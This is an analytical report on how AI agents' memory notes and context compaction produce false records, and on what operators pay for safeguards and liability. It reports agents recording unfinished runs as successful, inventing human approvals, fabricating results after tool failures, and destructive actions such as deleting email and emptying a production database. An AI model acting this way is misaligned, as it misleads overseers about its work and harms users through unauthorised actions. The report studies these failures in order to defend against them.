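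Ward writes that this has happened a few times. He thinks models slip into phrases such as "we decided" and "you approved" when they describe work done with a person. His account is the only evidence, and because the entry has no source attached, nobody can rule out that an agent misread a real message from him. The missing source also made the entry dangerous, because Ward's agents tend to question a stale or doubtful note but defer to one that cites a human decision.

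A larger test shows how such entries can arise without anybody inventing the underlying claim. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a fact or decision directly. In the other, the same content came from another source, such as the assistant's suggestion or a tool's report, and the user never adopted it. The researchers ran seven sets of instructions for writing memory, most adapted from existing products, on seven models.

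The systems omitted 74% of the claims that the user had never adopted. They saved 8% with the source's limits intact and 18% in a form that implied more authority than the source had. When a system saved such a claim, it therefore overstated its authority about two-thirds of the time. In the shop, a system might save the agent's suggestion "We could waive the return fee" as "The manager decided to waive the return fee".

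Zhan and colleagues then gave agents notes that kept the claim but not its source. The agents took the action the note called for in 50% of cases where the user hadn't authorised it and 49% of cases where the user had, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Naming the source in the note's text reduced unauthorised actions only to 41%, while a separate label showing what the note could authorise reduced them to 6%.

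Somebody can check an invented permission because it leaves a written sentence. If a note reads "The manager approved the list", software can look for the manager's message. But when a prohibition is lost, the agent's current context contains no sentence to check.

### Unfinished work recorded as done

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (Tamba, 2026) documents false records of work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The system stops a long-running command after it prints some results but before it finishes. The command's exit code, 143, shows that it was ended early, but the compaction summary records the partial output as confirmed results. Later sessions accept these results without checking them.

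In one case, a summary listed two runs as successful, but the output file contained 11 error messages and no successful entries. The claim carried over into a later session that used a different version of the model. Tamba compares this to mistaking a reading on a laboratory instrument's display for one saved in its data log.

The summary was a hallucination by the definition above, even though the model was recording output that really had appeared. That output didn't support the claim that the run had finished, and the exit code was evidence against it. The later session repeated the summary faithfully. *Slipstream* describes a related case in which a summary replaced the name of a confirmed person with a fabricated one, and the agent spent the rest of the task searching for the wrong name.

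An agent can also invent results before any compaction. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes agents that, after a tool fails, assert a specific result they never obtained. If the shop's payment program stopped after 40 refunds, its agent might tell the other 80 customers that their money was on its way. If the summary instead lost the record of the 40 payments, the agent might make them again.

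### Why an action costs more than an answer

In April 2025, the support agent for the coding tool Cursor told users about a policy that did not exist. A user can question an answer like that before relying on it, and the company can retract it, although some people may have already acted on it. When an agent runs a command, a mistake can take effect before anyone reads it. The effect may be easy to reverse, as when the agent moves an email to the trash, or impossible to reverse easily, as when it sends a contract to someone outside the company.

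An agent can also repeat a mistake quickly. The commands Yue's agent ran included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". In a chain of different steps, an error in one step can spoil later steps. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, such a system completes all 20 steps correctly about 36% of the time.

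High stakes should make an agent more willing to ask, as with the kettle's delivery address. But if the agent's context contains no trace of the manager's condition, nothing there suggests that paying might be a mistake, so the agent could still pay even if it weighs the risks perfectly. For actions like this, the operator needs an approval step outside the model, where compaction can't remove it.

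### Why these reports give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires counting both the failures and the opportunities to fail. Yue reported one incident, and nobody knows how many other people gave OpenClaw a similar instruction and had no trouble. Tamba reports four false records in 48 hours of one workflow and claims no wider rate. Ward noticed the false decision only because he was reading the agent's reasoning at the time, and he can't tell how many others he missed.

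Collecting more reports wouldn't solve this. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists Yue's case from a single press article. The story was newsworthy because of her job. A shop that quietly recovered some deleted emails would probably not appear in the database.

Experiments do count opportunities, but their results depend heavily on the conditions. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of rules on average, whereas 81% of instructions survived in the real coding sessions. They had inserted most of their rules into long conversations about other things, many assembled from unrelated exchanges, and mostly used open models. Real users' instructions usually concern the work in progress, and many describe the product itself. Even GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model, kept between 7% and 98% of the inserted rules, depending on the test.

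Losing a rule also isn't the same as breaking it. For sessions that go through compaction:

share with a violation = (share that lose the rule × violation rate without it) + (share that keep the rule × violation rate with it)

In the inbox experiment, this is 75% × 37% + 25% × 8%, or about 30%. An operator would have to measure these quantities on its own agent. The violation rate without the rule depends on how often the work gives the agent a chance to do what the rule forbids. The operator can measure the share that lose the rule only if the software saves the original conversation, because the summary doesn't show what it left out.

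## What operators have to build, and what it costs them

The invented shop needs several pieces of software outside the model. Its notes need a recorded source, something has to compare a claimed refund with the payment ledger, and the payment program needs a lock that compaction can't remove. The operator has to build or buy these, and they add different kinds of cost:

| Measure | Model calls | Delay | Storage | Staff time |
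|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and date on every entry | None | Milliseconds per entry | A few extra fields | Little after setup |
| Check before saving | One or more per exchange | None for the customer if it runs in the background | A score per entry | Reviewing doubtful entries |
| Rules for replacing entries | About one per new entry | The same | All retired entries | Settling disputes |
| Sufficiency test | One per question | Before every reply | None | None directly |
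| Handover to a person | None | Minutes or hours | Little | Minutes per question |
| Approval in code | None | Until somebody approves | A record of each approval | Minutes per batch |
| Logs | None | Little | The full input and output of every call | Investigating errors |

Research helps operators with some parts of this work more than others. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sorted 435 works on agents with lasting memory by the steps they covered. Of these, 269 covered retrieval, but only 87 covered checking an entry before use, 88 covered auditing and 27 covered undoing the effects of a bad entry.

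### A source and a date on every entry

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that stores each entry's writer, source system, creation time and history of changes. It also marks entries that contradict or replace one another. With similar fields, the shop's June note might look like this:

```
Fact:     The customer lives in York
Written:  20 June, by the note-writing model
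Source:   the customer's message of 20 June,
          "I'm at my sister's in York this week"
Status:   current, never confirmed
```

A reader can see the model's mistake by checking the customer's own words, and software can give the memory entry less weight than an address the customer typed into an order form.

An entry with a correct source can still become outdated, however. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) sets up a case in which an agent inherits a note based on a record from day 31. A new record replaces the old one on day 68, but nobody updates the note before the agent makes its decision on day 79. Nothing in the note or its link shows the change. One lookup would reveal the correction, but the agent can make only a limited number of lookups across all its notes.

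Expiry dates help only with facts that become less reliable with age. In *How do you stop an AI's guess from quietly becoming "fact" in the next tool?*, a discussion among users of the coding tool Cursor, one user recommends tying each fact to something the software can observe, such as a configuration file. When the file changes, the software downgrades the fact to a guess. The shop could tie a customer's address to their latest order in the same way.

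Recording all this takes little time, at least according to the makers of one memory product. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) reports a median of 17.2 milliseconds to save an entry under such controls. In a separate breakdown of an 11-millisecond save, checking whether a process may write and whether every store has finished took 0.044 milliseconds, though this doesn't include checking whether the entry is true.

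### Warning the model about its notes

The answering model also has to account for where a note came from. Arcade.dev, which makes tools for agents, tested a warning that its software places above stored notes. The warning states that another agent wrote the notes and that they may be out of date. Argha reports in *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default* that it cut "one class of context contamination" from 88.8% to 33.3%.

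That document, the summary of a conference talk, is the original source for the figures. It doesn't name the models, give the number of trials, define the contamination or report whether the warning made agents ignore correct notes. The percentages match eight out of nine (88.8%, truncated) and three out of nine (33.3%), so the test may have had as few as nine trials of each version, though a larger test could give the same percentages.

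*Your agent's memory is a software supply chain*, from AAIF, the industry body behind the conference, calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". This judgement seems right even if the figures are accurate. The warning adds only a few dozen tokens to each call, so operators have little reason to leave it out, but more than a third of the contamination remained. Zhan and colleagues had more success with a separate label showing what each note could authorise.

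### Checks before an entry is saved

Amazon tells its customers to check for inventions before they reach the memory store. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* sets out ten steps, which amount to this process:

1. A filter compares the agent's output with a reference text and rejects or flags it if the support falls below a threshold. The operator sets a higher threshold where errors are more dangerous.
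2. For important outputs, a second model call receives the original context and the output, and returns an assessment of how well they agree.
3. Only then does the operator's software pass the exchange to the memory service, which extracts facts from it. The software stores the results of the checks with each entry.
4. If a check detects a hallucination later, the software flags everything that agent saved during the session and alerts the other agents that share the memory.
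5. Logs of every call let staff trace the error and adjust the thresholds.

AWS warns against asking the model that wrote an output how certain it is, because it may sound confident about an invention.

The choice of reference text determines whether this process would catch the shop's false refund. On 5 November the notes contain no decision, so a filter that compares the reply with the notes should reject "We approved your refund on 3 November". If the filter misses it and the customer writes back to say thanks, that message will appear to confirm the refund when a later check uses the conversation as its reference. By 14 November the false entry is in the notes, so a reply that repeats it will pass a check against them. Operators therefore have to check replies about refunds against the payment ledger.

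The alert in step 4 has a similar gap. If staff discover the false approval on 2 December and flag only that day's entries, the original entry from 5 November stays in place until somebody traces it through the logs.

AWS gives no figures for how many false entries these steps stop or what they cost. Its *Appendix A* rates the risk of not validating what goes into memory as "High" and the risk of not monitoring for the spread of hallucinations as "Medium".

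A format check is much cheaper because it needs no model call. It can reject a tool's response with a missing field or a negative refund, but as tianpan.co's *Agent Memory Contamination* (2026) points out, it won't catch data that is wrong but well formed. "Refund status: approved" passes the check whether or not anyone approved the refund. Checks of meaning need a model and take longer. MemGuard, which sorts memory into separate stores by type, took about 18 seconds to write ten entries. If this work runs after the reply, the customer doesn't have to wait for it, but a customer who writes again quickly may get an answer based on the old notes.

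### Rules for replacing entries

A new entry that passes these checks may still conflict with an old one. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) lists six ways software can handle the new entry: add it, update an existing entry, merge the two, replace the old one, quarantine the new one or reject it.

Such rules can fail if software applies them in the wrong order. AAIF's *Agent memory* describes a fault that developers found in their own shared memory service. A check for duplicates could reject a new entry that contradicted an old one before the step for handling contradictions ran. In the shop, "The customer lives in York" differs from "The customer lives in Leeds" by one word, so a duplicate check could discard the correction and keep the old address.

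An operator also has to decide which sources outrank others for each kind of fact. According to AAIF's article, a recent speculative note should not override an older approved decision. For refunds, the shop might rank the payment ledger first, then a message from the finance team, and give no weight to the agent's own earlier replies. For home addresses, a direct statement from the customer should outrank anything a model inferred.

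According to AWS's guidance, its memory service marks outdated entries "INVALID" instead of deleting them, which leaves a record for tracing errors. But the service's default prompt leaves contradicted entries unchanged, so an operator should test whether the Leeds entry is actually marked invalid when the York entry arrives. According to AWS's *Release notes*, operators can also attach attributes to entries and retrieve only those with particular values, which is another way to keep outdated entries out of the context.

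The extra storage is cheap. Pump's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a third-party guide to Amazon's prices, lists long-term memory at $0.75 a month per 1,000 items, so storing a million retired entries would cost $750 a month.

Correcting other entries that relied on the retired one is harder. Ding and colleagues found that when a fact changes, systems rarely re-examine the summaries and other material based on it. If the shop retires the false approval, the note that the customer's bank is delaying the refund will remain unless the software has recorded that the note was based on the approval.

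### A test before answering

Before the agent replies, a separate model call can judge whether the notes support a definite answer, using Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficiency. This can stop the agent from inventing a refund decision when the notes contain none. It can't detect a false approval already in the notes, and it will sometimes prevent the agent from answering a question it would have got right.

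An operator should first try a plain instruction to answer only from the notes. In the pilot study of partly covered questions, adding one such sentence removed most gap-filling. The test is worth adding only if it catches errors that remain after that. Where a reliable record exists, ordinary code can do better than a model. For example, if the ledger has no row for the refund, the software can block any reply that announces a decision.

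The test delays every reply, but most operators could probably accept that. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 deployed agents for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Of the 53 who answered a question about speed, 66% could tolerate response times of minutes or longer. Only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed real-time replies, including teams whose agents talk to customers by voice.

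### A person to take the question

When the test fails, the agent can honestly reply that it has no record of a decision, but the customer still wants the money. The finance team can settle the question if the software passes on the customer's message and the relevant notes. The software also has to save the decision with its source, or the next customer message will trigger another handover.

Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use a second model to score each response. Experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without the sample, experts would never see a false response that was rated high-confidence. Checking the sample takes staff time even when nothing is wrong.

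### Approval that the agent can't skip

The payment program itself has to reject any payment that nobody has approved. In the shop, the agent would submit its list of 120 refunds, and the software would store the list and show it to the manager. Her approval would apply only to that list. The payment program would check each request against it and reject a changed amount or an extra customer, regardless of what is in the agent's notes.

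Operators can buy parts of this. AWS offers a workflow tool that can add a human approval step to an agent's work. AWS's automatic rule checks cost $0.000025 per request, according to Serverworks' *AgentCore Gateway + Policy の料金を整理する*, which copied the rate from Amazon's price page in March 2026. Checking all 120 refunds would cost 0.3 cents. The manager's time would cost far more, because reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take her an hour.

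A person can still approve the wrong action. *When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed* (Rapoport, 2026) describes a security company's test in which Claude Sonnet 5 was told to tidy up a test environment. In 10 of 12 runs, it ran a cleanup script that emptied the production database. Every earlier step looked ordinary, so a manager who was asked only "Run the cleanup script?" would probably have agreed. The request needs to name the database that the script will actually empty.

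Conditions can also change between approval and action. Ding and colleagues describe a method that checks them again when the action runs and stops it if they have changed. They also warn that an agent recovering from a crash may repeat a request in slightly different words, so that the receiving system treats it as new. The shop could prevent double payments by giving each refund a permanent number and refusing to pay the same number twice.

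### Logs that lead back to the error

Without logs, an operator may not be able to find the cause of a wrong answer, although logs don't prevent the first one. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra made controlled changes to the documents that groups of agents worked from. They found that judging only the final outcome missed failures visible in the record of individual steps.

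For each reply, the shop should save the model's full input and output, the model version, and the ID of every entry the model received. It should also keep the original conversation from before any compaction. Suppose a customer complains about the December reply, "our records confirm the approval". Staff can use the log to find the two entries behind the reply, then follow their sources to the conversation of 5 November. The saved input for that day contains no refund decision, so staff know that the model invented the approval and which later entries depend on it.

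AWS's memory service can send a notice whenever it creates or changes an entry (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory announces streaming notifications for long-term memory*, 2026). But an operator also needs to know which entries the software retrieved for a particular answer.

Text takes little storage. If each question produces 20 kilobytes of input and output, 10,000 questions a day add up to about 73 gigabytes a year. Privacy is a more serious problem, because a customer may ask the shop to delete their data. Ding and colleagues point out that a log designed so that nobody can alter it conflicts with such a request.

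### A calculation with invented figures

The figures in this calculation are invented. The shop's agent receives 10,000 questions a day, of which 500 have no answer in its notes. It currently gives wrong answers to 200 of those and passes the other 300 to staff. A sufficiency test would cut the wrong answers to 65 but also send staff 950 of the 9,500 answerable questions. Each handover costs $4, and each test costs $0.01.

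The test prevents 135 wrong answers a day. Staff receive those questions as well as the 950, so the extra cost is:

$4 × (950 + 135) + $0.01 × 10,000 = $4,340 + $100 = $4,440 a day

Dividing by 135 gives about $33. The test pays for itself only if an average wrong answer costs the shop more than that in refunds, complaints and lost customers. (This assumes that the agent would have answered the 950 questions correctly. If it would have got some of them wrong, the test is worth more.)

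About $28 of the $33 goes on handing over questions that the agent could have answered. Changing one figure at a time moves the threshold as follows:

| Figure | Lower value | Threshold | Higher value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a handover ($4) | $2 | $17 | $8 | $65 |
| Cost of a check ($0.01) | $0.001 | $32 | $0.10 | $40 |
| Answerable questions sent to staff (950) | 475 | $19 | 1,900 | $61 |
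| Wrong answers that remain (65) | 20 | $26 | 130 | $60 |
| Unanswerable questions (500) | 100 | $154 | 1,000 | $18 |

The last row keeps the error rates the same and changes only how many of the 10,000 questions are unanswerable. When few are, the check mostly sends answerable questions to staff. The price of the check hardly matters, so a more accurate one could be worth ten times as much. If a $0.10 check halved the number of answerable questions sent to staff, the threshold would fall from $33 to about $25.

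A check that withholds too many right answers can be very expensive. Setiawan's check, which compares two answers, reduced responses to misleading passages by about as much as this test reduces wrong answers, but it also withheld half of the right answers. If the shop's test sent half of the answerable questions to staff, the threshold would be about $145.

The shop could also run the test only on topics where gaps are common. Suppose 2,000 of the daily questions are about refunds and deliveries, and these include 400 of the 500 unanswerable ones. At the same error rates, testing only these questions would prevent 108 wrong answers and send 160 answerable questions to staff. The threshold would be about $10, and a false promise of a refund could easily cost more than that.

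The shop may run short of staff before it runs short of money. At six minutes each, 1,085 extra handovers a day take more than 108 hours of staff time, which is the work of about 14 people on eight-hour shifts.

### What operators report

Independent evidence supports the claim that people generally cost more than model calls, but it doesn't show what a handover costs. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said the cost of running their agents was negligible compared with that of the experts who would otherwise do the work, such as doctors and senior engineers. This may not hold for a shop, whose support staff earn less and whose agent answers far more questions.

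Human checking is still common. Of the 31 people who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on human checks. Of the 60 who answered a separate question, 68% said their agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks, so these percentages may not represent operators in general. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of teams that build products on language models, also found that the teams rely heavily on human judgement, although they would like to automate it.

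Most of the available figures for machine costs are sellers' prices and estimates. AWS estimates that a system that handles 8,000 chats a day and searches a set of documents costs about $1,300 a month, or roughly half a cent per chat. One cent per check is therefore plausible, though a stronger model or longer notes would cost more. At the memory prices Pump lists, 300,000 retrievals a month would cost $150, about as much as 38 of the shop's handovers.

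Memory can also save money, though here too the figures come from a company with a product to promote. Argha describes a coding agent that needed 30 turns and $1.31 to answer a question about an unfamiliar project. The next agent, which had notes left by an earlier one, answered in five turns for $0.16. These figures cover only the model's charges, not the cost of checking that the notes are still true.

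Operators also have to spend staff time measuring how often their own agents fail. Two of the teams in the study by Pan and colleagues needed months to collect and label data for their tests. The shop would have to label real questions to replace the invented figures above with its own. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 unanswerable questions and 20 wrong answers to them, so staff would probably have to read several thousand questions to get a reliable estimate.

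## Why the cost falls on operators, and how far vendors share it

If the invented shop's agent promises a refund that nobody approved, the customer complains to the shop. The shop has already paid for the checks that failed to stop the promise, and now it has to honour the promise or argue about it. The vendor whose model wrote the sentence usually pays nothing. The argument that operators bear the cost has four steps:

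1. The operator decides what its agent stores, and it holds the records that show which entries are true.
2. The vendor decides what the model does by default when notes are missing or conflict, but its contract leaves the operator to check the result.
3. A customer who loses money claims it from the operator, because that is the company they dealt with.
4. The operator can rarely recover the money from the vendor.

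These steps describe who pays now. Who should pay is a separate question, and the answer may differ between an invented refund, a wrong address and a lost instruction.

### Control over the memory

The shop chose its memory store and owns the payment ledger. Its vendor cannot find out whether a customer moved to York, so the operator is in control of most facts about customers.

An operator has less control when it buys the memory as a service. In the AWS-managed version of its service, AWS supplies the model that writes the notes and the model's default prompt. If that model records a customer's visit to a sister as the customer's home address, the operator can find the error in the stored notes, but it didn't choose the model, and it didn't choose the prompt unless it changed the default.

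OpenAI now supplies whole agents, which it calls dots. Its *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions dots take on their behalf, including purchases, and for providing suitable oversight (section 14). ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates this change to 30 September 2026 in its *Provision record*. The clause makes no exception for clear instructions that the software loses, so under this wording a user would be responsible if a dot deleted their email after compaction had removed an order to wait, even though OpenAI had supplied both the model and the agent.

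The vendor also controls how readily a model guesses by default. Two similar OpenAI models, given no instruction about guessing, declined to answer very different shares of the same factual questions. An operator can change this default with an instruction, but it has to know that the default needs changing.

### What the contracts leave to the operator

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 divide the risk in much the same way:

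| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Checking accuracy | The operator decides whether outputs suit its purpose and need human review, and must warn its users to check facts (D.3) | The operator is solely responsible (4.3) |
| What the vendor promises | No warranty that outputs are accurate or complete (L.2) | The service will match its documentation (12.1), but content may be inaccurate (12.2) |
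| Claims the vendor covers | Intellectual property (K.1) | Intellectual property (13.1) |
| Claims the operator covers | Those related to data it supplied or to certain kinds of misuse (K.2) | Those related to its application, its content or misuse (13.2) |
| Usual limit on damages | Fees for the previous 12 months (L.3) | Payments for the previous 12 months (14.2) |

OpenAI replaced its agreement in January 2026. The new edition keeps the 12-month limit, according to ConductAtlas, whose summaries a language model writes without human review. The version for US government agencies, approved in April 2026, has an identically worded accuracy clause. It drops the customer's duty to cover claims against OpenAI, but that is weak evidence of what a large company could negotiate, because US law largely prevents federal agencies from making open-ended promises to pay.

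Google's terms are similar. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) warned developers that the service may provide inaccurate content, and made them responsible for how they and anyone they shared it with used that content. ConductAtlas reports that Google Cloud's general terms of October 2026 disclaim all warranties as far as the law allows, and require customers to cover claims arising from their data and applications. For Co-Scientist, a research agent that Google offers as a preview, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* make customers "solely responsible" for verifying the accuracy of any output before they use or rely on it.

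The disclaimers usually matter more than the limit on damages. Suppose the shop pays its vendor $1,500 a month and its agent wrongly pays out $30,000 in refunds. The limit would be $18,000. To recover even that, the shop would have to show that the vendor had broken an obligation, and a vendor that never promised accuracy has probably not broken one by supplying a model that made something up. If the shop is in Britain and uses Anthropic's model, it would also have to bring the claim before an arbitrator in Dublin under Irish law (J.2 and M.7).

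Stored memory can make the operator's position worse, because the operator has to defend Anthropic against outside claims "related to" its inputs. Anthropic defines inputs as anything the operator or its users submit, which would include notes the shop's software retrieves and places in the context. A customer's lawsuit against Anthropic over a false statement about a refund might therefore leave the shop paying for Anthropic's defence, at least if the statement came from a note. The 12-month limit doesn't apply to this duty, and OpenAI also exempts such duties from its limit. An arbitrator or a court would have to decide how far "related to" extends. Anthropic loses the protection to the extent that a claim arises from its own violation of the law or breach of the agreement.

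The terms also require the shop to tell customers not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. This is sensible advice for questions about history or medicine, but a customer can only check with the shop whether it has approved a refund.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A 2024 Canadian case shows that a correct statement elsewhere may do little to help a company whose chatbot gives a wrong answer. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told him he could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the date on his ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused.

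An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still refused to pay, and Moffatt took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy through the link.

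Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This requires that a company owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on that site. Rivers saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. He ordered the airline to pay a total of C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

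The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no supplier of the chatbot was a party to the case. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the software may not have used a language model at all. The tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, though, and would apply to a false note in an agent's memory as well as to a badly written script.

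A misled customer would not necessarily get what the agent promised. Moffatt recovered money because he had relied on the chatbot's answer when he bought expensive tickets. The shop's customer would have a similar loss if they had bought a second kettle because the agent said the refund was coming. A customer who did nothing differently might have no claim of this kind, although the shop could still owe a refund because the kettle was faulty.

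### Rulings since then

About two weeks after the Canadian decision, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result about a business information website. The site's software had attached a public notice to the wrong company, so the company appeared to face removal from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator pointed out that the process was fully automatic, but the court held it responsible because it had chosen to publish information that way. The software was ordinary automation, but its error resembles that of an agent that records one customer's refund under another's name.

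Claims against software vendors have had mixed results. *Walters v. OpenAI* arose after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon realised this was wrong and didn't publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial. It found that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what he already knew. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and could not recover damages. The court took account of OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors.

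Warnings helped OpenAI in the Georgia case, while a link to the correct policy did not help Air Canada. The claims were legally different, since Walters sued for defamation and had not relied on the statement himself. But the facts also suggest a reason a general warning may protect an operator less than a vendor. The journalist was using a general-purpose chatbot and had other sources on the lawsuit, whereas Moffatt was asking an airline about its own rules. A notice that the shop's agent "can make mistakes" would probably protect the shop less when the agent is announcing the shop's own decision.

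*Mobley v. Workday* shows that people can sometimes sue a vendor directly for its part in a business customer's decisions. Derek Mobley, rejected for more than 100 jobs, alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. The ruling decided only that he could pursue the claim. It also relied on anti-discrimination laws that cover employers' agents, and a consumer who was falsely promised a refund has no such law to use.

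### European rules on AI and defective software

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or models and supply them under their own name, and on deployers, which use AI systems in their work. These categories don't exactly match vendor and operator. A vendor such as OpenAI is the provider of a general-purpose model, but a shop that builds its own agent on that model can be both the provider and the deployer of the resulting system.

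Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a model's provider to give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand what it can and cannot do. Operators might reasonably expect that documentation to cover how the model behaves when its context lacks an answer, but they then have to act on that information. The European Commission can fine general-purpose model providers that break their duties, but the money doesn't go to misled customers.

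Much stricter duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people for credit. Their providers have to design for accuracy, logging and human oversight. Under Article 26, deployers have to supervise the system and keep its logs. If they control the input data, they must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Stored notes about an applicant would be input data, so the Act would make the operator responsible for their quality. An agent that handles kettle refunds is unlikely to be high-risk. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, even to credit systems, because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

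Another law, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either point if the claimant shows that it is likely.

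The directive can also apply to companies that did not deal with the customer. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the component's maker can be liable alongside the product's maker, and the injured person can claim the full sum from either. A language model inside an agent could be such a component. The vendor could not rely on its 12-month limit against the injured person, because the directive bars companies from limiting this liability by contract. The contract could still affect how the vendor and the operator split the compensation afterwards.

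The directive changes little for the failures in the shop, however. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a false promise of money. It is more likely to apply if an agent loses an instruction and permanently destroys a person's private correspondence. The claimant would still need to show that the agent or the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and nobody yet knows how courts will apply that standard to a model that sometimes invents things.

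The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when somebody was at fault, but abandoned it in 2025. A European customer with a purely financial loss therefore still depends on national contract and negligence law, which in practice usually means claiming against the shop.

### Regulators and the vendor's exposure

A vendor's contracts with its customers don't bind regulators. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices whatever a company's terms say about accuracy. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had demanded documents from both companies in an inquiry into possible breaches of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, which are only distantly related to a shop's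 false refund. The inquiry is evidence that vendors face costs their contracts can't exclude, but it has not established that vendors owe anything to operators or operators' customers.

### Who could prevent the error most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm. Applied to an agent's memory, the principle doesn't pick out the same company each time:

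| Failure | What would help prevent it | Who can probably do this most cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| An invented refund decision | A default of reporting that the notes lack an answer | The vendor |
| A kettle sent to the wrong city | Asking the customer | The operator |
| A visit saved as a change of address | A stricter prompt for writing notes | Whoever supplies the memory software |
| An instruction lost in compaction | Summaries that preserve prohibitions | Whoever supplies the compaction software |
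| A payment without approval | A lock in the payment program | The operator |

The case for leaving the cost with operators is strongest when the correct answer depends on their own records. Training cannot teach a model whether a finance team approved a refund that morning. If vendors had to pay for every wrong delivery, operators would have less reason to keep their notes accurate, and vendors would raise prices for careful and careless operators alike. Vendors might also train models to refuse so often that the agents became much less useful.

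Vendors can also reply that they already spend a good deal on reducing hallucination. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, hallucinated much less often than earlier models when a tool was missing, and an operator gets such an improvement by changing models. Vendors now advertise hallucination rates, so competition gives them some reason to keep reducing them. But competition also encourages guessing, because vendors still compete on tests that reward it.

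The best argument for moving some of the cost to vendors is that a vendor sets the default once, while every operator that wants something different has to discover the problem, write an instruction and test it. If 20,000 operators each spent $1,000 on this, changing the default would save money overall as long as it cost the vendor less than $20 million. These figures are invented, and vendors don't publish what such a change costs. Operators also have to repeat the tests when they switch to a new model, which may behave differently.

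A one-sentence instruction stopped most gap-filling in the pilot study, so a vendor might answer that adding one takes each operator little effort. But the fix being so simple is also a reason to ask why the model needs it. The operators most likely to suffer are those that never learn the instruction is needed.

No single default suits every operator, since a quiz app may want guesses and a shop may not. However, an instruction can turn caution off as well as on, as it did when researchers told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit. An operator whose agent abstains too much will also soon hear from annoyed customers and overworked staff, but may not hear about plausible invented answers for weeks. Both points favour a cautious default, even if it is wrong for many operators, provided it doesn't make models decline many questions their notes answer.

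Vendors already accept a version of this reasoning for copyright. They defend operators against claims that a model's training data or output infringed someone's rights, and Google Cloud says its cover applies to both. One reason this makes sense is that the vendor chose the training data and the operator couldn't inspect them. The same is true of the training that shapes how the model behaves when a note is missing. The comparison is imperfect, because an operator can test for invented refunds far more easily than it can search the training data for a copied novel, and the operator's own instructions and notes affect every answer.

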